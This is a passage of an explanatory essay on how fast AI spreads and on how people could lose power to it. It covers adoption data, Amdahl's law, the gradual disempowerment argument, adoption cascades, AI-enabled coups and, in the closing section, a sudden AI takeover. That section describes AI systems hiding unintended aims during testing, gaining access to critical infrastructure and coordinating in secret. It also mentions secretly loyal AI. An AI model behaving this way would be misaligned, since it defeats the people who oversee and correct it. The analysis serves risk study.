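Their second premise is that better AI does not remove the later barriers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's central line, that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change." They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change whether people accept their view. Their example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, adds that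 the tasks easiest to test are the least like professional work, so test scores overstate how ready AI is for it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI would not be slow to spread once it existed. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can also do the work of adapting organisations to it. Rewriting procedures, training staff and drafting contracts are office work, so a sufficiently capable system could speed them up. It could do little to shorten an election cycle, a strike or a two-year trial of a new treatment. The lag should therefore shrink more where a manager can order the changes than where people outside the organisation have to agree to them.

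Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution to slow adoption in work where mistakes are serious. The AI Futures Project reads their essay as saying that such caution could delay adoption for decades, and doubts this. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors already used AI, but the AI as Normal Technology guide notes that "use" included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023, according to the guide. Those figures are old for this field. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that safety-critical fields will adopt AI slowly but objects to treating AI as merely a tool.

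The sharpest dispute is over AI that improves itself. Scott Alexander, who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, treats it as one of the two sides' main disagreements. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it, because they think an AI system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. In 2025 they also thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it, but that was before Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on automating their own research. In a footnote they concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

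Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep AI systems under control without first aligning them, and that this does not look especially hard. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Readers can accept the essay's economic argument and still reject this one. Slow diffusion gives a legislature time to act, but it does not ensure that anyone controls the systems already in use.

Their forecast is partly a recommendation, because they say many limits on AI's power should stay outside the technology, where AI cannot remove them. Liability rules and licensing requirements are such limits, and a government that wanted faster adoption could repeal them.

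The two have largely held to their position since. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology* in February 2026, they and Justin Curl applied the framework to law and argued that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. One reason, which they had given earlier, is that lawyers compete, so if both sides use AI to produce more arguments, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

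In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs because American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Thompson was more worried about misuse, and they accepted that slow diffusion offers little protection against it, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. In a post the next day, they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, but they still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

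### How widely organisations use AI

Adoption looks very different depending on what surveys count. In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cited a 2024 estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Newer figures are higher. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms saying they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). That share includes firms that use AI for a single newsletter as well as firms that rely on it for every order.

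Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The factories David studied showed a similar pattern, with motors spreading for years before productivity rose, although the unchanged share would also fit a technology that never pays off.

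Governments tend to measure their adoption of AI by counting projects. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI for 2024, up from 571 the year before, and that uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. These totals do not measure how many decisions officials have handed over, because a translation tool and a system that ranks benefit claims each count as one use.

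Programming has adopted AI much faster. By Anthropic's own count, AI now writes most of the company's code. Programmers had less to rebuild than AT&T did because their work was already digital. They could test a result within minutes, undo it if it failed, and proceed without the agreement of a customer or regulator. Anthropic's staff also know the technology unusually well and have a commercial reason to use it. Few public offices share these advantages. A court has no similar way to test a judgment, and restoring a family's benefits after six months does not undo the harm of losing them.

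### The steps people still do

Even in software, speeding up one step has produced much smaller gains in the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (summarised in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and release it, and users have to want the result.

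Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of a process's original time that a technology affects, and s is how many times faster it makes that share, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of a process 10 times faster. That part now takes 8% of the original total time and the other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole process takes 28% as long and runs 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the process would still be only 5 times faster. If AI made 95% of the process 100 times faster, the whole would run 16.8 times faster, and it could never run more than 20 times faster however fast that 95% became.

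The formula can be applied to the software results, where a 180% rise in coding activity means 2.8 times as much. If programmers were writing code 2.8 times as fast, a 30% rise in releases would be consistent with coding having originally taken about 36% of the time. Instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. These estimates are rough because 180% is the top of the range and more code does not always mean faster progress.

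The real speed-up can be smaller than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the human steps stay the same length. If officials have to check the AI's work and the human steps grow from 20% to 30% of the original time, the speed-up in the first example falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

### How a long lag can end quickly

The same arithmetic can make a lag end abruptly. For example, a permit might take 100 working days, in ten steps of ten days each. The agency automates the steps one at a time, and AI cuts each automated step from ten days to a tenth of a day.

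| Steps automated | Days per permit | Speed-up so far | Further gain in speed from automating one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 50.5 | 2.0 | 24% |
| 8 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 91% |
| 9 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 990% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | none left |

If the agency automated one step a year, permits would be about nine times faster after nine years and 100 times faster after ten. Someone extrapolating from the first eight years would badly underestimate the speedup in the tenth.

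Removing each human step saves the same 9.9 days, though, so the reward grows only for an organisation that gains from speed or volume. A permit office with a fixed number of applications saves about as much in wages by removing the last step as the first, and may see no reason to hurry. A software company, a trading firm or an AI laboratory can use all the extra output, and may lose business to a rival that removes its last human step first.

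Some of the last steps may also remain with people because they are the hardest to automate, and others because the law requires a person. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI usually speeds up parts of a workflow that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. A bigger reward for automating the last steps will push managers to look for a way round these obstacles, but they may not find one.

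The opposite happened at AT&T, where the gain from automating shrank as the company moved from large cities to small towns. Both patterns can occur together. Within one organisation, the last human steps become increasingly expensive to keep, while across a country, the smallest offices may gain little from automating and may keep their staff for decades.

In many public bodies, the only step not automated will be an official's review. In a ten-step permit process, once the other nine steps are automated, a ten-day review takes up 92% of the total time. The agency could keep the review and still get the full speed-up by telling reviewers to spend ten minutes on each file. Permits would then take less than a day, and an official would still sign every one.

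## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small decisions could cost people their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its owner asked. For example, an agency might use AI to issue permits faster. If the official who signs them spends only ten minutes on each file, she has lost much of her effective control, although nobody set out to take it from her.

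They also presented the argument at a machine-learning conference in 2025, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It is a position paper, a paper written to defend a view. It draws on economics and history and reports no new data, so the argument's strength depends on whether its premises hold.

### Six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
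2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its profits to change a law, for example, and then profit from the new law.
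6. If several systems drift far enough from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI did the work instead, wages would disappear, and firms would have less reason to produce for households.

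Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and spread ideas would remove that limit.

The pressure to automate could also build before the technology is ready. Students avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, and firms stop hiring trainees. When the technology is ready, fewer people can do the work, which strengthens the case for automating it.

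### Richer, but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, of which households buy 140. They consume twice as much, but their spending now directs 14% of production instead of 70%. The rest might go to data centres and power stations that serve other AI systems. Now suppose those systems also compete with people for land and energy, and the prices households pay triple. The money that bought 140 units then buys about 47, a third less than households bought at the start.

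Relative disempowerment could look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe a hypothetical state that has less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, but whose citizens can no longer change what it does. They compare human culture in such a world to Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before.

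People will disagree about how bad this would be. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that judging this requires deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who has never had much say in government might accept losing influence if their standard of living didn't fall.

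### What a state needs from its citizens

The state is the clearest case because governments have needed their citizens in several ways. Citizens pay taxes and do the work that creates the wealth to be taxed. They serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and most obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed rulers to educate their people and give them political rights. Even dictators need security forces that will follow orders.

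A government that wants to halve state pensions at present has to expect a strike that would cut its tax revenue, officials who leak the plan, police officers who hesitate to clear a square of protesters their parents' age, and defeat at the next election. If AI does most of the country's work, a strike has little effect on tax revenue. Software that administers pensions wouldn't leak the plan on moral grounds, and automated surveillance can identify the protest's organisers before they fill the square. Voters can still remove the government, but this only helps them if the next one can understand the pension system and change it.

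Ministers would have ordinary reasons for each step. AI systems work at night, apply rules consistently and don't build power bases. A government that declined to use them might fall behind its rivals militarily. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI increasingly for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the absolute version of this loss of influence, the law becomes too complex for people to follow without AI, and the state treats human involvement as a source of error or a security risk.

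### How an institution changes under the same rules

Most of this could happen without a change to the constitution. Political scientists have long studied institutions that change while their rules appear unchanged. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen classified the ways this happens in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen developed the classification in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). The four main forms of change are drift, layering, conversion and displacement.

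A statute might require an official to consider the file before deciding each benefit claim. Drift occurs when the rule stays the same but circumstances change its effect. For example, claimants might use AI to write more and longer claims while the agency hires no extra staff, so officials come to depend on summaries written by software. Layering adds new rules beside the old ones. Parliament might create a fast track on which software decides simple claims, and five years later 95% of claimants might use it, though the statute still contains the old procedure.

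Conversion means putting an existing rule to a new use, as when the agency's lawyers conclude that reading a summary counts as considering the file. Displacement means replacing the old rule, here by repealing the official's duty and assigning the decision to the software.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the form of change to depend on how easily defenders of the old rule can block a formal change and how much freedom officials have in applying the rule. People who want change tend to add a layer or let the rule drift when its defenders are strong. Displacement and conversion are more likely when the defenders are weak.

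For AI, this suggests that a popular law requiring human decisions might stay in force for decades but gradually stop mattering. A ruling like the Albanian court's, that a technological system cannot replace officials' powers, would hinder displacement. Courts would find drift harder to stop because it involves no new law to strike down.

### The evidence from oil states

Historical cases can help show whether states serve people worse when they need them less. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

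In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He considered three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce demands for a say in government, oil money pays for repression, and an oil economy may not create the kinds of jobs and education that help people organise.

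Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that made them authoritarian before they produced any, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

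Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that oil had held back democracy only since about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. If that is right, a resource weakens democracy only when the government collects the money.

Evidence from oil states is a limited guide to the effects of AI. The later effect that Andersen and Ross found is mainly that autocracies with oil are less likely to become democracies, which is different from an established democracy becoming less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The effect of AI could be larger, however, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and a state that could replace them with AI would depend on its people less than any state in the data.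 The money from AI may also go elsewhere, because many governments would be trying to tax companies based abroad.

"Serving people worse" is also ambiguous. It can mean leaving people in poverty, or leaving them with a fair standard of living but little say over who governs them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on schools, hospitals and public-sector jobs. Their citizens are closer to the second case, relative disempowerment.

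Taxes may also matter less than the comparison suggests. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees strongly with Kulveit and colleagues, doubts the link between taxation and representation. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark in the 2012 US election campaign about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks people's power depends more on their ability to stop working or rebel.

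Pensioners are also a difficulty for that view. They cannot strike and rarely riot, but politicians court them because they vote. So formal rights can protect a group whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners live in countries where other people still staff the ministries, courts and police, so their case doesn't show whether voting rights would protect everyone once the state needed hardly anyone's labour.

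### Ownership, redistribution and AI advisers

People might keep their influence by owning the AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen's response to *Gradual Disempowerment* assumed that humans would own and control AI systems. Mowshowitz answers that owners will let the systems act on their own, because owners who interfere will earn less.

Even without AI, people can own companies without controlling them. Someone with a workplace pension may own a small part of hundreds of companies and direct none of them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats lost it to other people rather than to AI, though, and many of their families stayed rich for generations. Their history suggests that property can protect a comfortable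 life for longer than it protects influence, but people who own little don't have that protection.

Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this might prevent poverty but would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for their income, which would give it economic power over them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore urges governments to pass such a tax while they still have reason to care what citizens think. An early law would help, but a later parliament could repeal it. Mowshowitz supports a tax in principle and asks how an inspector would separate AI income from human income once AI directs most people's work.

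Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, systems that represent an individual's interests and can keep up with the AI on the other side. Suppose a housing authority changes its rules in a 900-page document. A tenant's delegate could read it in minutes, explain what she would lose, find 10,000 other tenants who object and help them agree on an alternative. That would meet two of the conditions for effective control, because the tenants would know there was something to object to and could agree on what they wanted instead. To make the authority carry out their proposal, they would still need votes, a court, or something the authority wanted from them.

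An AI adviser also has to be loyal to the person it advises, which is harder to ensure if the same company supplies advisers to both a tenant and the housing authority. People could lose influence even while they work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting alone. If these teams win because their work is cheaper or better, but the work reflects values that people working alone would not have expressed, important work will drift away from human values even though every team still includes a person.

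Kulveit and colleagues regard direct limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that imposes one may lose ground to countries that do not. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. Their pessimism is reasonable but stronger than history supports, because many countries have kept bans on child labour and other costly rules despite competition from countries without them.

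### Slow damage and sudden failure

A slow loss of control could also end in societal collapse, according to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, with "accumulative" ones. In her main scenario, AI-enabled manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until one further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

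In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose influence without such a shock, while everything appeared to work. Other writers sometimes merge the two ideas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as disruptions that accumulate until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It illustrates this with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over people's jobs until they can no longer afford to live.

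Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts. In the first, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people use machine learning to pursue what they can measure. A police force might train a system to reduce reported crime and end up with fewer reports but no less crime. As such systems take over more of society, the measured results keep improving while people lose the ability to steer towards what they actually want. In the second, which he calls "going out with a bang", training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

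The second part depends on AI systems having aims that nobody gave them, so reliably aligning AI would prevent it. Alignment alone would not stop gradual disempowerment, because competing firms and governments would still have reasons to hand decisions over to AI. Avoiding Kasirzadeh's scenario would instead require a society robust enough to absorb shocks.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that in both accounts, people mostly look on as society slides towards disaster. He expects more opposition, based on history. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

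Jedlička expects AI to divide society between people whose living depends on it and people it has displaced. He doubts that the same process would unfold everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and in China the Communist Party tightly controls AI. Even the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

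Jedlička points to a real gap but overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms that would limit AI, but they treat these as measures people might choose, and say little about the chance that displacement would itself provoke resistance.

A simple calculation shows how much resistance matters. Suppose people begin with all the influence over a society's consequential decisions and lose one percentage point in the first year. Without resistance, each year's loss is 30% larger than the last. Resistance lowers that growth rate for every point of influence already lost, by one percentage point if it is weak and by two if it is strong.

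| Total influence lost after | No resistance | Weak resistance | Strong resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.0 points | 8.6 points | 8.2 points |
| 10 years | 42.6 points | 29.3 points | 22.0 points |
| 13 years | 97.6 points | 43.3 points | 27.5 points |
| 20 years | 100 points | 57.9 points | 30.8 points |

People lose everything in the first case, while in the other two their losses level off at about 60 and 31 points. The rates are invented, but other rates would produce a similar pattern. After five years the three societies look almost the same, so an early decline in human influence would not show whether Jedlička or Kulveit's team was right.

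Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI weakens resistance as it spreads. They expect automated security forces to predict unrest and stop it before it threatens a government, and they expect firms and countries that hold back on AI to lose out to those that do not. Jedlička's examples partly support this reply, because he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

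The reply is weaker for the early years of a transition. Police officers can refuse orders until machines replace them, and strikes still do damage until AI does most of the work. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when they had lost the least and many might not yet see a reason to resist.

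Jedlička does not estimate how likely effective resistance is or turn his mechanisms into a forecasting model. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it.

### How long "gradual" might take

"Gradual" here means that people would lose influence through many small replacements, over any number of years. Mowshowitz compares the word to "slow" in "slow takeoff", which can mean a handful of years. He says the writer Benjamin Todd thought the process could take five to ten years, but Mowshowitz himself thinks people could pass the point of no return sooner. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported in October 2026 that researchers believe people should start preparing now.

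Longer estimates exist, but there is little evidence for them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions in which people still vote and pass budgets after AI has taken over the real decisions. In its simulation, human capacity to govern falls below the level needed for recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These estimates come from a numerical model in a short workshop paper, and no observed institution has followed such a course.

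If the process took five years, a legislature that needs three years to change a law would have time for only one attempt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain influence. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained how that could happen by comparing mass delegation to AI with handing the world's work to 100 billion employees. People who wanted to reverse the handover would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop them.

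The last chance to reverse course might also come well before any obvious harm. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away. Extinction would come later because robots would take longer to replace physical work. If his guesses were right, people would live for five to nineteen years in a society they could no longer control.

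## How a transition could turn abrupt

People could lose influence slowly for years and then lose most of what remains in a few months. Fast progress in AI is one possible cause, but institutions can also change suddenly while the technology stays the same. Firms might copy one another in adopting AI, or a crisis might push a government to hand AI systems decisions it had kept for people. A small group of people or AI systems might seize power. Some changes are much harder to undo than to make, so a brief disturbance can have permanent effects.

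### Waiting for others to go first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

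If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the riot ends with one participant. Because two almost identical crowds can behave so differently, Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does.

He also gave a general rule. If F(x) is the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, and a share r has already joined, the share in the next round is F(r). The process stops when F(r) = r.

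Organisations might hand decisions to AI in the same way. An insurer may fear complaints if it is the first to let software decide claims, and higher costs than its rivals if it is the last. Suppose insurers' thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the industry, a case Granovetter also examined. Firms with thresholds at or below zero go first, and every firm reviews its rivals' behaviour once a year. The two industries below differ only in the spread (standard deviation) of their thresholds.

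| Share of insurers that let AI decide claims | Standard deviation of 12 points | Standard deviation of 13 points |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| After 4 years | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| After 8 years | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| After 9 years | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| After 10 years | 3.9% | 44.9% |
| After 11 years | 4.0% | 93.7% |

Adoption levels off at about 4% in the industry with the narrower spread. In the industry with the wider spread, the number of insurers using AI quadruples between years nine and eleven. A forecaster might expect adoption to level off in both, because the yearly increase shrinks in both over the first four years. In the industry with the wider spread, a legislature that needs three years to change a law would have to start in year seven, when only 12% of insurers had switched, for the law to take effect before the share passed half.

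This can only happen if organisations can see what their rivals do and lose more by holding out as more rivals switch. These conditions fit insurers or trading firms better than courts, because a family court does not lose cases to a faster court in the next town. Nobody has measured such thresholds for AI, and most firms hand over some decisions rather than all or none.

The riot example also exaggerates how much depends on one person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) changed the model so that people occasionally act against their own thresholds and can drop out after joining. Similar groups then mostly reached similar outcomes. A little randomness can start a cascade even when nobody is willing to go first. For example, an insurer short of staff might let software decide claims for a month, and its rivals might follow. Groups can still get stuck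 at a level of participation that few of their members want.

### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

Thresholds are hard to observe because people hide their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. They could lose their jobs or worse if they spoke out, but hiding their views is also uncomfortable, and more so for some people than others. When the opposition seems to grow slightly, those who find hiding their views hardest speak out. This makes the opposition look bigger, so others follow. A government can therefore look secure until shortly before it falls.

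His main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah went into exile, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Lenin misjudged the Russian revolution in a similar way. In a speech in Switzerland at the start of 1917, he doubted that his own generation would still be alive when it came, but the tsar fell within weeks.

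Public support for human control of institutions might be equally insincere. Suppose 80 of a ministry's 100 senior officials privately think software decides cases better than their staff do, but all 100 say in public that a person must always decide. If a respected official publicly admitted to the private view, the ministry could abandon the principle within weeks. Employees may also do the opposite, praising an AI system their managers have bought while privately distrusting it. Anonymous surveys would be a better guide to either group's views than public statements.

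Kuran noted that some conflicts, such as prolonged civil wars, emerge gradually and take a long time to resolve. His theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because nobody can be sure what people are hiding until they stop hiding it. In a later interview with Persuasion, Kuran extended the argument to the Arab Spring, Brexit and Donald Trump's election. The two votes are weaker examples because both were close enough for polling errors of a few points to cause surprise, even if few voters had lied.

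### Changes that outlast their causes

A system shows hysteresis when the conditions that would undo a change differ from those that caused it. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and each claim costs $40 when people decide it. Installing AI software costs $5 million, or $10 per claim over five years, so the agency switches only once the software's running cost falls below $30 per claim.

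After the switch, the agency dismisses its caseworkers. Hiring and training new ones would cost $15 million, or $30 per claim over five years, so the agency would return to human decisions only if the software cost more than $70 per claim. At prices between $30 and $70, it would stay with whichever it was already using, caseworkers or software. If the supplier cut its price to $29 for a year and then raised it to $65, the agency would keep the software and pay far more per claim than its caseworkers used to cost. If the agency kept some trained staff in reserve, returning to human decisions might cost only $3 million. It would then do so once the software cost more than $46 per claim, but managers looking for savings would be tempted to cut the reserve.

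Whole industries can behave like this too. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding from a similar model was that a group may have several stable outcomes. In the insurance industry with the narrower spread, adoption normally stops at 4%. If a subsidy lifts it to 10% and then ends, adoption keeps rising to nearly 100% within eight years, even if every insurer can reverse its decision each year. If the subsidy lifts it only to 8%, adoption drifts back to 4%. To reverse the change later, a regulator would have to push the share below about 9%.

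Hysteresis can make the effects of a short price cut, subsidy or crisis last for decades, though it doesn't make the change itself fast. Jedlička cites railways as an example of this lock-in and notes that the best technology doesn't always win. He attributes America's adoption of a standard track gauge largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War. The war mattered, but most southern railways kept their wider gauge until 1886, more than twenty years later. After months of preparation, they moved the rails on over 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Lock-in can therefore end quickly if everyone agrees on a date, though an agency going back to human-led work would also need people who remembered how to do it.

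### A seizure of power by a few people

Tom Davidson, who developed one of the takeoff models, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the fact that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. But a coup is deliberate, and its decisive phase could last only days.

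Davidson distinguished two kinds of coup in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025). In a military coup, officers abruptly and illegally replace the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one by one. Venezuela went from a fairly healthy democracy to authoritarian rule this way, and nobody can name the exact day it happened.

Davidson also drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that most soldiers in a military coup want above all to be on the winning side. They therefore do what they expect other soldiers to do, so a minority can win if the rest believe it has already won. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) treats coups as a similar coordination problem. It separates how strong the regime is, what participants would gain from a successful coup, and how good their information is.

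AI could reduce the need for such coordination. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to one person while everyone else trusted them.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than anything their opponents had.

A commander with enough obedient machines would not need to convince thousands of soldiers that everyone else had already joined.

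The third danger grows if progress is fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that accelerating growth widens a small lead even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another. If both economies grow by 3% a year, the leader's is 3% larger, but if both double every year, it is twice as large. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides existing political and military authority. This scenario assumes that nobody else has a comparable system, which is doubtful if rival companies are only a few months behind.

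Davidson accepts that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, although he thinks they have recently looked less secure against executive coups. He also describes a coup in Ghana after which the military handed power back, because discontent was widespread and the country could not function without other people's cooperation. He replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. That AI would have to do most of a country's essential work, including physical work, so the need for cooperation should remain an obstacle to coups for some time.

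*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A dictator can frighten or reward a general, but neither threats nor loyalty to the regime would motivate an AI agent. This argument is strong if the agents are unreliable, but a system that dependably followed its owner's instructions wouldn't need threats or loyalty to motivate it. The danger of a human coup is therefore greatest if developers learn to make AI obedient, and a plotter who relied on disobedient AI might lose power to it.

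Power can also shift without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes deliberate coups from an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. That dependence could grow for years, and the change would become abrupt only when the company used this leverage, for instance by refusing a government order.

Even a successful coup would not be permanent under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* if people still had a realistic way to reverse it. Courts, elections, strikes and foreign pressure have all helped to end dictatorships. The new rulers' AI would have to overcome all of these for the coup to last.

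### A takeover by AI systems

In a sudden AI takeover, no person ends up in charge. The argument that this could happen assumes that developers build AI systems with unintended aims, and that the systems plan well enough to see that people would stop them. It also assumes that the systems hide those aims during testing, that people give them access to important networks, weapons or factories, and that when the systems act, they defeat people who have AI systems of their own.

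*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares a sudden AI takeover with the 1973 coup in Chile, where the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. Six months earlier, his coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970, but popular support did not protect him once the military defected. The paper suggests that an AI takeover could be similarly sudden if AI systems coordinated remotely and gave few signs of their plans.

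The comparison with Chile is limited. Chile had a warning, because an army regiment had staged a failed revolt with tanks that June. The dictatorship also still depended on people, and it ended in 1990 after its leader, Augusto Pinochet, lost a plebiscite. AI systems that could maintain themselves would not depend on people, so they would have no reason to hold such a vote.

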